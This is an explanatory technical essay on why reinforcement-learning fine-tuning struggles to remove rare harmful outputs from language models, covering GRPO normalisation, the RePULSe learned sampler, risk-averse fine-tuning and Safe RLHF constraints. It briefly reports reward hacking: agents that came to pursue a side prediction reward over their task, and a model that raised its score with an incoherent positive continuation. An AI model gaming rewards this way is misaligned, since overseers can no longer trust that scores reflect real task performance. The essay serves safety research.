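The simplest training method, REINFORCE, samples an answer y to a prompt x and adjusts the model's internal weights in the direction

(r(y) − b) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here r(y) is the answer's reward and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The baseline b is usually the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. The last term is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely. Training therefore makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

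The formula covers only answers that the model has written. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model samples it. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, because other answers become more likely or because the model learns to avoid similar text.

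Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, and training samples answers in groups of eight. The chance that a group contains a harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999^8, about 0.08%, or one group in 1,250. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found similarly rare harmful outputs, which for some queries appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

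A simplified example shows how this slows learning. Suppose a language model can give only two answers, a good one with reward 1 and a harmful one with reward −L, and it gives the harmful one with probability p. The average reward is 1 − p(L + 1). If one adjustable setting controls the odds between the two answers, the average update to that setting is proportional to p(L + 1) when p is small. Changing the setting by a given amount also changes p in proportion to p, so p falls at a rate proportional to p², and 1/p grows by the same amount with each update. If halving the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 takes 1,000 updates, the next halving takes 2,000 and the one after that 4,000. A larger L speeds up every halving by the same factor, but each still takes twice as long as the last.

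Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which helps to keep the text fluent but stops the failure rate from reaching zero. If the penalty has weight c, the best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/c), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With c = 2, if one answer scores ten points below another, its odds relative to the other fall to about 1/148 of their original value, and no lower, however long training lasts. Zhao and colleagues note that, with this penalty, a model near its best average score can reduce bad outputs further only by lowering that average.

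### How group normalisation hides severity

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular way to train language models, especially on maths and coding. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and replaces r − b in the formula above with

A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

The result is called the advantage. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight score the same and the eighth scores d points less. The group mean is d/8 below the common score, so the seven good answers are d/8 above the mean and the failure is 7d/8 below it. The variance is

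(7 × (d/8)² + (7d/8)²)/8 = 7d²/64

The standard deviation is therefore √7 × d/8, and the failure's advantage is

A = −(7d/8)/(√7 × d/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.6

The size of the failure, d, has cancelled out. The table shows the result when the seven good answers each score 1.

| Score of the failed answer | Advantage with the division | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.6 | −0.09 |
| 0 | −2.6 | −0.88 |
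| −500 | −2.6 | −438 |
| −2,000 | −2.6 | −1,751 |

In GRPO, a slightly clumsy answer and a catastrophic one have the same effect on training if each is the only failure in its group. In a group of size G, a single failure has an advantage of −√(G − 1). Reward clipping also reduces the penalty for a large harm, but it leaves small differences in reward unchanged, while GRPO enlarges them.

That enlargement can also cause problems. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, the attempts differed only in this extra reward and in a small penalty for invalid actions. The division scaled these differences up to full size, and the agents came to act in ways that suited the prediction reward instead of the task.

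Severity does affect the advantages when a group contains two different failures, but not always helpfully. Suppose six answers score 1, one scores 0 and one scores −500. The worst answer pulls the group mean down to about −62, so the answer that scored 0 gets an advantage of 0.37, almost the same as the six good answers. Training then makes that mild failure more likely. Subtracting the mean causes this, so it would happen even without dividing by the standard deviation.

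### Whether to drop the division

Some methods, such as REINFORCE with a baseline, don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, drop this division from GRPO because work on an earlier variant, Dr. GRPO, found that it introduces bias. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved both quality and diversity when the scores came from a noisy reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

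Keeping the division also has advantages. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that it speeds up learning under certain conditions by letting the model take larger steps on some prompts and smaller ones on others. In the example above, training without the division would make ordinary updates in 1,249 groups and then a far larger one in the next, which could destabilise the run.

Dropping the division can also cause trouble when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, rewarding both correct calls and correct formatting. With standard GRPO, 76% of outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, although accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately before adding them, which raised correct formatting to 81% and improved accuracy.

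Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, also normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. If the reward and costs are added together first and then divided by the standard deviation of the total, raising the weight on one cost changes that standard deviation. This changes how much the reward and the other costs influence training, even though their weights stay the same. In their experiments, separate normalisation kept a learner closer to its limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a maths task without reducing performance.

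Separate normalisation still doesn't account for severity. A single failure in a group of eight has a normalised cost of 2.6, however severe it is. The designer can compensate by treating catastrophic failures as a separate cost with a larger weight, but that requires a way to recognise them.

### A learned sampler of bad answers

Zhao and colleagues tackle the shortage of bad samples directly. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write the bad answers that the main model might give. The sampler's target is to produce each answer with a probability proportional to

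p(y | x) × exp(−βr(y))

The first factor favours answers that the main model is likely to give, and the second favours answers with low rewards. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in 10,000 and scores ten points below every other answer. With β = 1, the second factor multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so failures make up 69% of the target. A perfect sampler would produce five or six failures in a group of eight answers. A real sampler only approximates the target, so the method reweights the sampled answers to correct for the difference, as in importance sampling.

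The loss that training minimises has two parts:

loss = −(average reward) + α × (average log-probability of answers from the target)

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own answers, and the second lowers the probability of bad answers from the sampler. The best values of α were usually between 0.1 and 0.2, because higher values hurt average performance too much and lower ones removed fewer bad outputs.

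Unlike ordinary importance sampling, RePULSe deliberately leaves bad answers overrepresented in the second part of the loss and uses the first part to maintain the average. The sampler's target changes as the main model improves, so sampling stays focused on the bad answers that are still relatively likely. This addresses the cycle in which a learner's improvement removes failures from its training data.

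Zhao and colleagues first tried comparing the sampler's bad answers and adjusting the probability of each according to its reward. This made the least bad answers more likely, and the main model soon learned to write answers that were bad but not the worst. The final method makes every answer it draws from the target less likely.

### Tests of the learned sampler

In a toy test, the small model DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier provided the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

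The standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, cut this probability quickly at first but only slightly after that. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a much lower level. All the methods had nearly the same average reward, so the difference would not have been visible from the average alone. The toy test included no penalty to preserve fluency, and by the end RePULSe's main model typically wrote phrases such as "member member".

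The other tests used longer answers and 20,000 training prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke harmful replies. A reward model scored the answers, and Zhao and colleagues counted those scoring below a threshold as bad.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
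| Approximate range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad answer | −5 | −7 |
| Test answers per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe generates two sets of answers at each step, one from each model. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model only half as often as the others. It still offered a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs in both settings, though in the smaller one only at low rates of bad outputs. It also did better than a version that looked for bad answers among the main model's own samples, which suggests that the learned sampler matters. Models trained with RePULSe also seemed more robust to adversarial prompts.

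These tests can't detect the one-in-a-million failure rates that motivated the work. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 3,300.

Zhao and colleagues describe several other limits. The results probably depend on training the main model nearly to the point where it stops improving. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to settle, and the standard methods did far better than RePULSe because they had made twice as many updates. The sampler also has to keep finding new kinds of bad answer, which may be harder with larger models. If the original model rarely fails, the sampler may have too little to learn from at the start. Finally, the sampler is trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do damage if someone stole or released it.

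### Training on the worst answers

Another approach keeps the main model's own samples but trains only on the worst of them. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2024) adapts the method of Greenberg and colleagues to text. As in that method, training starts with whole batches and gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring answers.

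In the experiments, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive way and toxic comments in a non-toxic way. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Original GPT-2 | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Toxic comments from Wikipedia | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
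| Toxic text from the web | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The results for toxic text varied little between training runs. For film reviews, the difference between the last two columns is less certain because each method had only three runs, with widely varying scores. GPT-J, a larger model, also scored better on film reviews with the risk-averse version (−1.11) than with ordinary training (−1.51), but in a single run.

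A higher score didn't always mean better writing. One review called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This raised the score from −2.99 to 0.69, compared with −1.50 with ordinary training.

The "tail" in these results consists of difficult prompts, not unusually bad answers to ordinary prompts. A model could do well on every difficult prompt and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to an ordinary one. Training on the worst part of each batch wouldn't help with this until the model happened to sample such an answer.

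*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of rare answers. Its objective is the CVaR of the possible answers to each prompt, and a single model can switch between levels of caution after training. The main experiments used a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The table compares the adjustable model with models trained at one fixed level using Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The safety scores come from a model that rates harmfulness, and higher scores mean safer answers.

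| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Fixed, on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The model in the first row was trained in nearly the ordinary way, on the average outcome. On safety, it scores nearly as well as the others across the worst 80% of outcomes but is clearly less safe in the worst 20%. Focusing training on worse outcomes had no apparent drawback on this task. On film reviews, the model trained on the worst 10% scored lower across the worst 80%, though these scores varied a lot between runs. The adjustable model did well at both the 80% and 20% levels, though it had trained on neither.

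The strictest level in training was the worst 10%. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 makes up only a thousandth of that tail, so it would still rarely appear in training. Liu and colleagues also leave open how a designer should choose the level for a particular use.

### Separate reward and cost models

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) explains that the first learns from people's judgements of which answers are more helpful, and the second from their judgements of which are more harmful. Training then maximises the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. As with the separate threat signals described earlier, a designer can change the weight on harm without training a new helpfulness model.

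The limit still applies to an average. Chaudhary and colleagues object that very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 999 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 500, the average cost is about −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. A yes-or-no cost, as in the method of Girgis and colleagues, prevents this because a safe answer can't score below zero. The limit then becomes a maximum failure rate, but training must estimate that rate from samples. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 answers and the true rate is one in 1,000, 61% of batches of 500 answers contain no failure, and each of those batches reduces the penalty.

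Later work replaces the limit on average cost with stricter conditions. HC-RLHF, from 2025, requires a high-confidence guarantee. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* requires that the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost, so many safe answers can't offset a few very harmful ones. But a model that fails as often as the reference still meets this condition, and confirming that the condition holds for very rare costs takes very many samples.

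Research on simulated navigation and movement tasks suggests when stricter limits are likely to work. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found that policies could meet an average limit while a few episodes far exceeded it. The tail was controllable when a policy could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and successful, as in the movement tasks. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare. Text is probably more like the movement tasks, because a model that fails once in 10,000 tries already gives a safe answer almost every time.

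### Risk-seeking training for exploration

Some recent methods use risk sensitivity for the opposite purpose, to help a model find rare good answers. Jiang and colleagues train models on maths problems with exponential utility, but with a positive β, which favours the best outcomes. The advantage of an answer is

A = (1/β) × (exp(βr)/(group mean of exp(βr)) − 1)

In one test, a learner could choose among 100 actions and initially strongly favoured one with a reward of 0.6, although another had a reward of 1. Ordinary training stayed with the first action, while training with β of at least 4 found the better one. On maths problems, the method raised the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, with little or no loss of accuracy on single attempts.

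This is useful when someone can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, but it weakens the training signal from a rare failure. If seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0, the failure's advantage is −0.88 when β is close to zero and only −0.24 when β = 4. If the failure scored −500 instead, its advantage at β = 4 would still be about −0.25, because the advantage cannot fall below −1/β when β is positive. A cautious learner would use the same formula with a negative β, and at β = −4 the failure that scored 0 would have an advantage of −1.52.

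One exploration method, *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), gives more weight to the lowest scores than to the highest, because low scores come from questions that the model hasn't yet learned to answer. It groups several questions together so that the model can still learn even when it answers one of them wrong every time. The low scores came from maths, image-based reasoning and coding problems that the model couldn't solve, so the results don't show whether the method would reduce harmful text.

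### Harms that the reward model misses

All these methods need a score that identifies the harm, and reward models are poorly suited to measuring severity. They usually learn from pairs of answers, and the difference between two scores represents how consistently people prefer one answer to the other:

probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A score difference of 5 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the time. If people choose a good answer over a crude insult as often as they choose it over a dangerous drug dose, the two bad answers get about the same score. Comparing the bad answers directly helps only a little. If people prefer the insult 99.9% of the time, the scores differ by about 7 points, even if the dangerous dose does thousands of times as much damage.

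The reward model may also fail to detect a harm. RePULSe's sampler searches for low-scoring answers, so it doesn't target harmful ones that score well, and on harmless prompts it tended to produce nonsense. Suppose a reward model detects nine out of ten harmful answers and training eliminates all of those. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would then fall to about one in 100,000, and more samples could not lower it further. Liu and colleagues partly checked for such errors by evaluating the answers with a different language model, which gave broadly similar results, but a harmful answer that both models failed to detect would still count as good.
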